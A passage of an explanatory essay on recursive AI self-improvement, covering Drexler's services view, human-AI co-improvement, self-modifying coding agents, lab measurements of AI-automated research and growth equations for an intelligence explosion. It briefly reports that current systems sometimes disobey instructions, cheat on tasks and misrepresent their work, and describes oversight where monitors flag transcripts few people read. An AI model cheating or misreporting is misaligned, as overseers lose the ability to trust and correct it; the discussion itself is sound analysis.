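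Drexler's best argument against the seed AI is that AI services would already be speeding up research by the time anyone could build one. An AI that can rewrite itself into something far more intelligent must first be good at developing AI. Its developers, who will have worked with its less capable predecessors, can apply that skill to their ordinary research straight away, without confining it to one system and waiting for that system to improve itself. Drexler thinks advanced AI development could produce self-transforming agents but doesn't need them.

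The argument has weak points. In the second step, Drexler assumes that research divides into tasks that somebody can specify and check. If a good researcher's most valuable skill is noticing that the team is working on the wrong task, it is hard to say which service would have it. In the third step, he assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every human task, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. Like Good, he also leaves open how quickly the returns to research diminish.

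Drexler sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects people to build general agents unless someone actively prevents it, partly because the services would make agents easier to build.

### From separate tools to language models

In a later essay, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that the loop is already running. He calls it "systemic", meaning that the improvement happens across a whole system of people and tools rather than in a single AI that improves itself.

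His example is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, a computer has to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error. For a model with one weight, w, that predicts w × x when the right answer is t, the squared error is (wx − t)², and its rate of change as w changes is 2x(wx − t). With x = 3, t = 12 and w = 2, this comes to −36, so raising w reduces the error. The formula for this model takes one line of algebra, but the formulas for a network with many layers take far more, and researchers once had to work them out by hand for each family of models. The software package Theano and its successors automated the algebra. More people could then build neural networks and try new designs, and together with large datasets and faster chips, this led to the rise of deep learning.

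Automatic differentiation fits Drexler's description of a tool that removes friction, but it isn't a good example of strong feedback because it can't be used to produce a better version of itself. Once the algebra takes almost no effort, there is also little left to save. Any benefit to toolmaking came indirectly, through the networks that researchers built with it and the people who later used those networks to write software. Drexler accepts that relaxing one bottleneck brings only incremental change, but he says that removing all of them would mean a revolution, and he sees similar advances arriving in many parts of AI research at once. For instance, better methods for choosing a model's training settings often reduce the computation needed for the search by a factor of ten or more compared with trying every combination on a grid.

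Language models differ from the separate services of 2019, because one model can write code, review results, use other tools and help train other models. Drexler answers that coordinating tools is another task, so his argument doesn't depend on how general any one tool is. But the difference may affect how fast AI improves. If twenty services do the research and one of them improves, the other nineteen stay the same until somebody upgrades them. A better model that does all twenty jobs improves them all as soon as the laboratory installs it. That is closer to the old picture of a system improving itself than Drexler's account suggests, though it still doesn't give the model any goals.

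### Should people stay in the loop?

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, argue that developers should stop aiming for AI that improves itself without people. Developers should instead train AI to collaborate with human researchers, from choosing a problem to analysing the results. Weston and Foerster call this co-improvement and think it would be faster and safer.

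They argue that a team of people and AI should make faster progress than either alone, because the two have different strengths and current AI isn't good enough to do all the research itself. They note that AI skills improve most when developers target them, as happened with coding, and that nobody has made a comparable effort to train and test AI as a research partner. The biggest advances in AI combined new data with new methods, and people found them only after years of work and many dead ends. A good AI partner might shorten that search. They also argue that collaboration is safer, because people who take part in every step have more chances to steer the research, while an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified version of "solving AI" that leaves out what humans need.

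Unlike Engelbart's critics, they expect the human half of the system to improve too, because each side is supposed to increase the other's ability and understanding. If that works, it answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. But people learning from an AI would still learn at the speed of a human brain, while developers can replace the AI with a better one.

Co-improvement may not last. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, and they say that success would produce a superintelligence able to improve itself. By their account, then, collaboration is faster only for a time. Once people slow the research more than they help it, a laboratory that wants speed has a reason to remove them. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes companies that already want to build such a superintelligence, including a start-up that advertises "safe, self-improving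 superintelligence". It also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused both that company and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

Drexler's 2019 report also partly answers the safety argument. It separates participating in AI research, which may slow the work down, from guiding it (setting objectives and assessing results) and monitoring it for danger. Drexler thought people could guide and monitor the research from outside the loop without slowing it down. If so, steering it doesn't require a human collaborator at every step. Weston and Foerster could reply that people who no longer take part in the research will soon lose the understanding they need to guide it, and nobody has shown that they would keep it.

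### Does slow adoption slow the loop?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, don't expect people to fall behind in this way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world at about the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity and the internet, because people and institutions take time to adopt it. They also reject comparing AI with unaided humans. They see no useful sense in which AI is "more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI", since people have always extended their abilities with tools. If so, each better model also makes its users more capable, which lets them keep pace with AI.

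Slow adoption is a strong constraint in places like hospitals, which can't change their procedures every time a laboratory releases a model. But a laboratory can use its own model to train the next one without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. Drexler distinguishes basic AI research, whose products go straight back into research, from applications, which affect the outside world and need much more human involvement. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies before most offices had adopted the previous model.

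Adoption could still affect the loop indirectly. Laboratories need money for chips and power, and much of that money depends on customers. If Hanson is right, they may also need the small insights that only a wide range of users can provide. A laboratory's own staff use its coding tools, which helps, but Engelbart's team also used their own tools and didn't pull ahead of others.

A person with an AI can always do at least as well as the AI alone, provided the person knows when not to intervene. But we can infer little from this about how fast the pair improves. If the person ends up only approving whatever the AI suggests, the pair improves at the AI's speed, slowed only by the time spent on approval. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to compare AI with people who have tools, but the comparison is an argument against an intelligence explosion only if those people keep contributing something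 that limits the pace.

### Which step is the slowest?

Whether better tools can set off an intelligence explosion depends on whether they speed up the slowest step in making the next tools. Engelbart's tools sped up writing and communication, but if Yudkowsky was right, having good ideas took much longer. In AI research, the slowest step might be deciding which experiments to run, waiting for them to finish, or getting enough chips to run them on. If a model can write the code for an experiment in ten minutes instead of a week, but the laboratory's computers are booked for the next month, the main result is a longer queue of experiments. If the model is also good at predicting which experiments will fail, researchers can cancel those and reach the next improvement sooner.

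The slowest step also changes. Once coding is quick, choosing what to try and checking the results take up more of the time, so a tool that helped a great deal last year may help very little now. A model could write nearly all of a laboratory's code and still leave the time between improvements almost unchanged. Weston and Foerster want to train AI to do more of the remaining steps, while Drexler expects developers to automate all of them eventually. Of these steps, only choosing what to try seems like it might require an AI with its own goals.

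## How do language models help build their successors?

Building a new language model takes a laboratory months, and the model it already has can now help at almost every stage. If the current model is N and the next one is N+1, the work goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers decide what to change, such as the network's design, the data or the training method, and try out candidates in small experiments.
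2. Engineers write the training program and collect the data.
3. The program runs on a large cluster of chips. It first trains N+1 to predict text, a stage known as pretraining.
4. It then trains N+1 to follow instructions and complete tasks, a stage known as post-training.
5. Staff test N+1 and decide whether to use it, and the laboratory starts on N+2.

Model N doesn't edit its own weights at any of these stages. Its weights are stored in a file that stays the same however many copies are running. The copies produce text, such as code, data, scores and suggestions, which engineers use to train N+1. During training, an optimization algorithm calculates how to change N+1's weights. Sometimes N+1 begins as a copy of N and is improved through more post-training, but even then the algorithm, rather than N, determines the changes.

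### Where model N comes in

Much of a language model's help in building its successor consists of writing and debugging code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes AI research as a series of steps that include designing an improvement, writing tests for it, catching bugs during training and adding the winning ideas to the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest, so a model that finds faults quickly can save a lot of time. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix. Anthropic reports that this took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments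 had broken. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has ended its sessions.

Language models can also make training data. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who said that GPT-5 "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop" in which the previous model helps generate data for the next.

A model can teach its successor things that it can't do reliably itself, provided there is a way to check the answers. Suppose N solves a certain kind of maths problem on 20% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts at each problem, it will get at least one right answer on about 89% of the problems, because 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. A checking program throws away the wrong answers, and N+1 trains on the right ones. N+1 may then solve such problems on its first attempt. Without a reliable check, N+1 would also train on N's mistakes. *What if automating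 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) observes that recent progress in maths and coding has relied on quick, checkable feedback, and that a field like biology may have to depend on slower and noisier results from the real world.

No program can check whether an explanation is clear or a research plan is sensible. For work like that, staff can write a marking scheme and have N grade the answers that N+1 gives during training. This allows far more grading than people could do, but N+1 also learns N's biases. If N gives higher marks to longer answers, N+1 will become long-winded.

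A language model can propose experiments, write the code for them, start them and read the results. At OpenAI, the average number of experiments run by each researcher who runs any reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI notes that use of its coding agents also increased, but that its computing power has grown a lot since 2025, so it's hard to tell how much of the rise in experiments came from AI.

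Finally, N can speed up kernels, the low-level programs that tell a chip how to do the arithmetic. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, did this for Google's own Gemini models. In AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test measures each new version, and the best versions go into the next round of prompts. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to break up large matrix multiplications, which made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

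The gap between 23% and 1% suggests that this kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve is a clear case of a model helping to train its own successors, but 1% is a small gain. In Anthropic's speed test, Claude made some training code 52 times faster, but Anthropic says this should not be read as a speedup of real training. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

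### How can a predictor do research?

Pretraining only teaches a network to predict text, so it isn't obvious why it would be able to repair a crashed training run. The pseudonymous writer janus offered an explanation in *Simulators*, a 2022 post on LessWrong. On this account, a language model is a simulator, and the people and characters in the text it produces are simulacra. The model is a bit like the laws of physics, which determine what happens next without aiming at any outcome. The same model can simulate a chess player who wants to win or one who wants to lose. janus argued that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and that the model's own ability limits how skilful they can be.

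If a text looks like the notes of a competent researcher, the most likely continuation is whatever a competent researcher would write next. One can put this as a formula:

P(next line | text so far) = Σ P(author | text so far) × P(next line | author, text so far)

The sum runs over the kinds of author who might have written the text. Suppose one experiment log in ten comes from an expert. Experts make a certain kind of careful remark in half of their entries, while beginners make it in one entry out of twenty. After one such remark, the probability that the author is an expert rises from 10% to 53%. After a second, it rises to 92%, so a good prediction has to be close to what an expert would write. The network needn't do this calculation explicitly, but its training favours predictions that agree with it.

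A language model's predictions are only text, so engineers put the model inside an ordinary program that can act on that text. When the model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the real output to the text, and the model continues from there. If the output is an error message, a competent researcher's notes would probably continue with a diagnosis, so the model writes a diagnosis and a command to test it. Together, the model and the program can repair a failed training run, even though the model is only continuing a text about somebody who wants to repair it.

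When a model does research by predicting text, it can reproduce human errors. If the notes it is continuing look like a beginner's, the best prediction includes a beginner's mistakes. Pretraining also doesn't train a model to favor a fix that works over one that merely sounds right. And no one better than the best researchers so far has written any text to learn from, so it is doubtful that prediction alone would take a model much beyond them.

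### What changed in late 2024?

Since late 2024, laboratories have also used reinforcement learning to train their leading models on whether they succeed at tasks. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times, and a program tests each attempt. In a simple version, an attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If three of ten attempts pass, the average is 0.3, so each success counts as +0.7 and each failure as −0.3. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, so the model learns what works in addition to what a researcher would write.

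Here the model trains on its own attempts, which is the closest ordinary training comes to a model improving itself. But the tasks, the tests and the algorithm all come from outside the model being trained. People may write the tasks and tests themselves or have N write them.

According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, developers were using reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of all major general-purpose models by October 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when these reasoning models arrived. However, OpenAI released its first reasoning model five months later, in September, and timing alone couldn't show that reinforcement learning caused the speedup.

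The models that now write code for Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore task-directed systems rather than pure predictors. If they speed up AI research, at least the work they do doesn't require an AI that chooses its own goals. But that wouldn't show that a pure predictor could do the same work, because no leading laboratory relies on one. All the evidence about today's models is consistent with the view that research needs some kind of agency.

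Reinforcement learning might also give a model aims that go beyond the task. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Cheating isn't good evidence of such aims, though, since a model that has learned to pass tests may cheat only to pass the current test.

### Can an agent rewrite its own program?

A coding agent consists of a language model and the ordinary program around it, which supplies its tools and runs its commands. An agent can read and edit that program, even if it can't make sense of the model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this, the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The name refers to a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a program rewrites itself once it has proved that the change would be useful. The newer system replaces the proof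 with a test:

1. Start a collection with one simple coding agent.
2. Pick an agent from the collection, show it records of its failures, and have it change its own code.
3. Test the new agent on problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software.
4. Add the new agent to the collection if it still works, and go back to step 2.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems, compared with 20% for the original. The language model's weights stayed frozen. The agents' changes to themselves included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a way to generate several solutions and pick the best. Scores rose less when a fixed agent wrote all the changes, so the agents' improvements did help them make further improvements. This is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky had in mind.

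The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to a seed AI than anything in the ordinary development cycle, because it edits its own code. It didn't need goals of its own to do so. People chose the benchmark, and a simple procedure picked the agents and prompted them to change their own code.

This rewriting is much weaker evidence for an explosion. Eighty rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would have run out, as EURISKO's did. The weights were frozen, so every new idea had to come from the same language model. The benchmark, SWE-bench, also measures skill at fixing bugs rather than at training better models. Ordinary training has raised SWE-bench scores more than this rewriting did. Anthropic reports that in two years models went from solving a few per cent of the benchmark's problems to solving nearly all of them.

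### How much of the research does AI do?

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company measures this share in lines of code and considers it conservative, because the count misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes code generated by other software. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code vary greatly in value.

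Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, tries to cover the rest of the research as well. It introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research and development work on a scale that Epoch AI devised. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explain the main levels:

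| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution without a human |

In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic built the prototype index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to do the rating, so the rise may partly reflect how the models interpreted those records.

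At AL4, a human supervises the task but can't follow everything the AI does. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made over a billion decisions that month. Automatic monitors check the agents' actions for danger and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. People may look at far more of the agents' finished work, but a laboratory can evidently keep humans in charge of the research while software does nearly all of the monitoring.

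OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. An hour of an agent's time may not be worth an hour of a researcher's, so this ratio measures how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much they achieve.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every category of work had grown since January, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output. Counting words may understate planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence while the code for a project takes thousands of lines. Still, planning's small share is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people set the priorities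 and judge which ideas to pursue.

### Where do the models still need help?

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's own data, over the previous six months people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. This doesn't contradict the claim, since interns need help too, but it means that people often did more than set the task and collect the result.

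Anthropic has tested Claude's judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

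The test favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model with this record could give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, but if it took over every decision, it might replace more good choices than bad ones.

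It is harder to judge how well AI systems carry out whole research projects. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One accepted paper doesn't show how often such a system produces good research.

Language models can also still fail at debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

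Newer models haven't closed the gap in ordinary work either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which staff gave six models real tasks from their own jobs. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index. Epoch studies AI but doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks differ from a laboratory's, but the result is a reason not to infer research ability from benchmark scores.

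### How much faster is the research going?

Researchers at Anthropic think that AI helps them enormously. In a poll of 130 of them in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put the figure at around 12, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

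These are weak measurements. Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower than four. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

Even accurate answers would be hard to convert into an estimate of overall progress. Anthropic once estimated that doubling its progress would take productivity gains about ten times as large as the ones it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a much lower requirement, guessing that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. If that guess is right and the poll was accurate, Anthropic was already close to doubling its pace of progress in March.

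A better measure is how quickly the models improve. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its September system card, which describes its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) gives the estimates as at least 1.5 in that card and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5.

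The most thorough investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, and estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace plausible.

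The estimate also depends on the method. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other laboratories. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning works best, so progress on messier work may have been slower. The public can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic redacted most of it.

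METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of it, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. On that reading, METR's central estimate is compatible with Anthropic's finding in September that AI had not doubled its pace. METR also had results from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks from her reading of the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. The estimates are too uncertain to settle the matter.

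Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, not through fully autonomous contributions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, although the researchers also described "signs of life". If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it has done so with people leading the work and giving models their tasks.

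## When does AI-assisted research become self-accelerating?

If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, as METR estimates, it may settle at the new speed, or it may keep rising because each improvement brings the next one sooner. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the pace to keep rising without extra people or chips from outside the loop. Economists use a short equation to work out when that happens.

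### A model of research progress

The equation describes software efficiency, A, which doubles when a laboratory learns to train a model of a given ability with half as much computing. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the skill of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Research effort, R, makes A grow. Doubling the effort usually less than doubles the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work. Progress also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. The economist Charles Jones put both effects into a model of innovation in 1995, and researchers now apply it to AI:

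dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here δ sets the overall productivity of research. Doubling R multiplies progress by 2^λ, so the more duplication there is, the further λ falls below 1. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

If A rises by 1% while effort stays the same, the growth rate falls by about β%. A laboratory that added no staff or chips and got no help from AI would therefore slow down.

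Now suppose that better software also increases research effort, because models do some of the research. Let e be the percentage by which R rises when A rises by 1%. The growth rate gains λe per cent from the extra effort and loses β per cent because the remaining ideas are harder. It rises only if λe is larger than β, which is the same as:

(λ/β) × e > 1

The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. If a laboratory permanently increases its effort by 1%, its software eventually becomes about r% more efficient than it would otherwise have been.

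Take λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, so that r = 1.5. The outcome then depends on how much research effort rises each time A doubles:

| Rise in effort when A doubles | e | r × e | Time the next doubling of A takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 52% longer than the last |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.57 | 20% longer |
| 59% | 0.67 | 1 | The same |
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 | 19% shorter |

With a 30% rise, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, instead of 52% longer. The laboratory progresses faster than it would without AI, but it still slows down unless it adds people or chips, so its progress is not self-accelerating. The threshold for self-acceleration is a rise of about 59%, because 2^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.59.

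Like Bostrom's equation, this one has no term for an AI's goals or for whether it works on itself.

### Where do people come in?

People affect the result through e. Researchers usually assume that e equals 1 for a fully automated loop, because a laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers when its software becomes twice as efficient. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* makes this assumption by treating cognitive labour as proportional to the level of software. These efficiency gains add researchers without making each one more intelligent, so the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and says that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

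More capable models might raise e above 1. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, improving each AI researcher could increase research effort more than a proportional increase in their number would.

If people still do part of the work, e will usually be lower, but it needn't fall below the threshold. Suppose research effort combines human labour, H, and AI labour, L, in this way:

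R = H^(1−s) × L^s

If H stays fixed and L grows in proportion to A, then e equals s. With r = 1.5, progress accelerates as long as s is more than two thirds, so people can hold the remaining weight of just under a third. In this model, a human-led loop can sustain its own acceleration.

The formula can overstate the effect of extra AI labour, though, because it assumes that AI labour can make up for any shortage of people. If every project has to wait for a decision that only a person can make, then once the people are fully occupied, more AI labour adds almost nothing and e falls towards zero. So the amount of work people do matters less than whether the rest of the research has to wait for them.

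The letter r can cause confusion here because Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, which is the total power of A in the equation when e = 1 and plays the same part as p in dy/dt = yᵖ. Ord's r and the ratio λ/β both exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, so either can be used to check whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on Ord's r. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, the ratio is 1.5, Ord's r is 1.3, and each doubling takes 81% as long as the one before. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but Ord's r is only 1.1 and each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before.

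### How large are the returns to research?

Researchers can estimate r from history. If A grows at a steady rate, the extra effort must be just cancelling out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case:

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

If software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. If effort only doubles while efficiency triples, r is about 1.6 (ln 3 ÷ ln 2).

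*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure effort. Its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals, given by Chan and colleagues, are wide, at 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields. Taken at face value, these estimates make acceleration more likely than not once AI does all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

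But published papers are a poor measure of effort. Many language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. That idea owes a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill suspect that including more outside research would raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the AI companies.

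There is also reason to think that r is too high. Laboratories greatly increased their computing power over the period, and some ideas work well only with a lot of it. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Part of the apparent return to research may therefore be a return to buying chips, which a laboratory with fixed hardware wouldn't get.

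The separate values of λ and β are even less reliable. Averaged over the three fields, the central estimate of λ is 1.40. That would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although λ is supposed to account for the work they duplicate. If growth is steady, the data determine only the ratio λ/β, not the individual values.

Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by OpenAI's research inputs between 2022 and 2025. Each year, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. They gave computing two thirds of the weight because that is about its share of research spending. This gives an r of about 0.96, so changing the measure of effort moves r from well above the threshold to just below it.

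Even a precise estimate of r might not apply to a fully automated laboratory. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply that number many times within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so with enough researchers it predicts enormous progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

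### What if experiments need more chips?

Setting e to 1 assumes that research needs only labour, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where computing keeps its two-thirds weight and the laboratory can't get more of it. Then e is one third, so doubling the AI labour raises research effort by only 26%. This divides all their estimates of r × e by three. Even the highest falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and acceleration would require r above 3.

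In that calculation, enough extra labour can still make up for any shortage of computing. Other formulas limit how much extra labour can speed up research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers one in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers, with today's computing, would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Progress can't accelerate indefinitely under such a formula, because e falls towards zero as research approaches the limit. But while progress continued at 30 times the present speed, a year's worth would take about 12 days. This could still count as an intelligence explosion under the looser definition, years of progress in months.

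Nobody knows which formula is closest to the truth. Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, better software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to. A small experiment may not reveal what works in a large training run, but researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones.

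Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen computing budgets to different researchers and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, computing isn't much of a bottleneck.

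Better models also bring in revenue, which a laboratory can spend on chips for the experiments and training that produce still better models. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of these economic loops to that of the research loop and check whether the total exceeds 1. A laboratory whose research loop has a strength of 0.57 would pass the threshold if the economic loops contributed more than 0.43. This kind of acceleration would be slower because it requires making chips and building data centres. Laboratories also get most of their money from investors rather than revenue, so the growth of their funding depends partly on what investors expect.

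### Have laboratories reached the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this for current AI. They split e into two parts. One is how much more capable models become when software efficiency rises, and the other is how much research effort rises when models become more capable. They measured capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

They assume that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so r is 1. In Epoch's data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 goes with a rise of 6.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points to keep progress from slowing, which means growing by about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Under these assumptions,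 Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is roughly 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that AI progress isn't currently self-sustaining, although the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

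The 9% may well be too high. It relies on people's own guesses about their productivity, and quadrupling staff productivity increases total research effort by less than four times, because research also needs computing. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are Opus 4.8's lead.

But 9% is an average, and whether the threshold has been crossed depends on how much the latest point raised productivity. If the first eight of the 16 points had raised productivity by only 10% in total, the other eight would have raised it 3.6-fold, which is more than 15% a point. The average can therefore be below the threshold even if the latest gain is above it.

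By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported a roughly 12-fold gain. Spread over 16 points, that gain would be almost exactly at the threshold. The internal model is presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so even a 12-fold gain would fall somewhat short of it on average.

The assumption that r equals 1 matters just as much. Estimates of how fast software efficiency grows range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If it grows tenfold while research effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% a point, which the 9% estimate would exceed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold.

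The answer is so sensitive to r that the calculation can't establish which side of the threshold a laboratory is on. Whitfill and Cunningham say much the same in their METR note, where they call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues take the result as a sign that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold. That is plausible given the trend, but a better measurement of r could show that the gap is much wider or doesn't exist.

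### What would the AI get better at?

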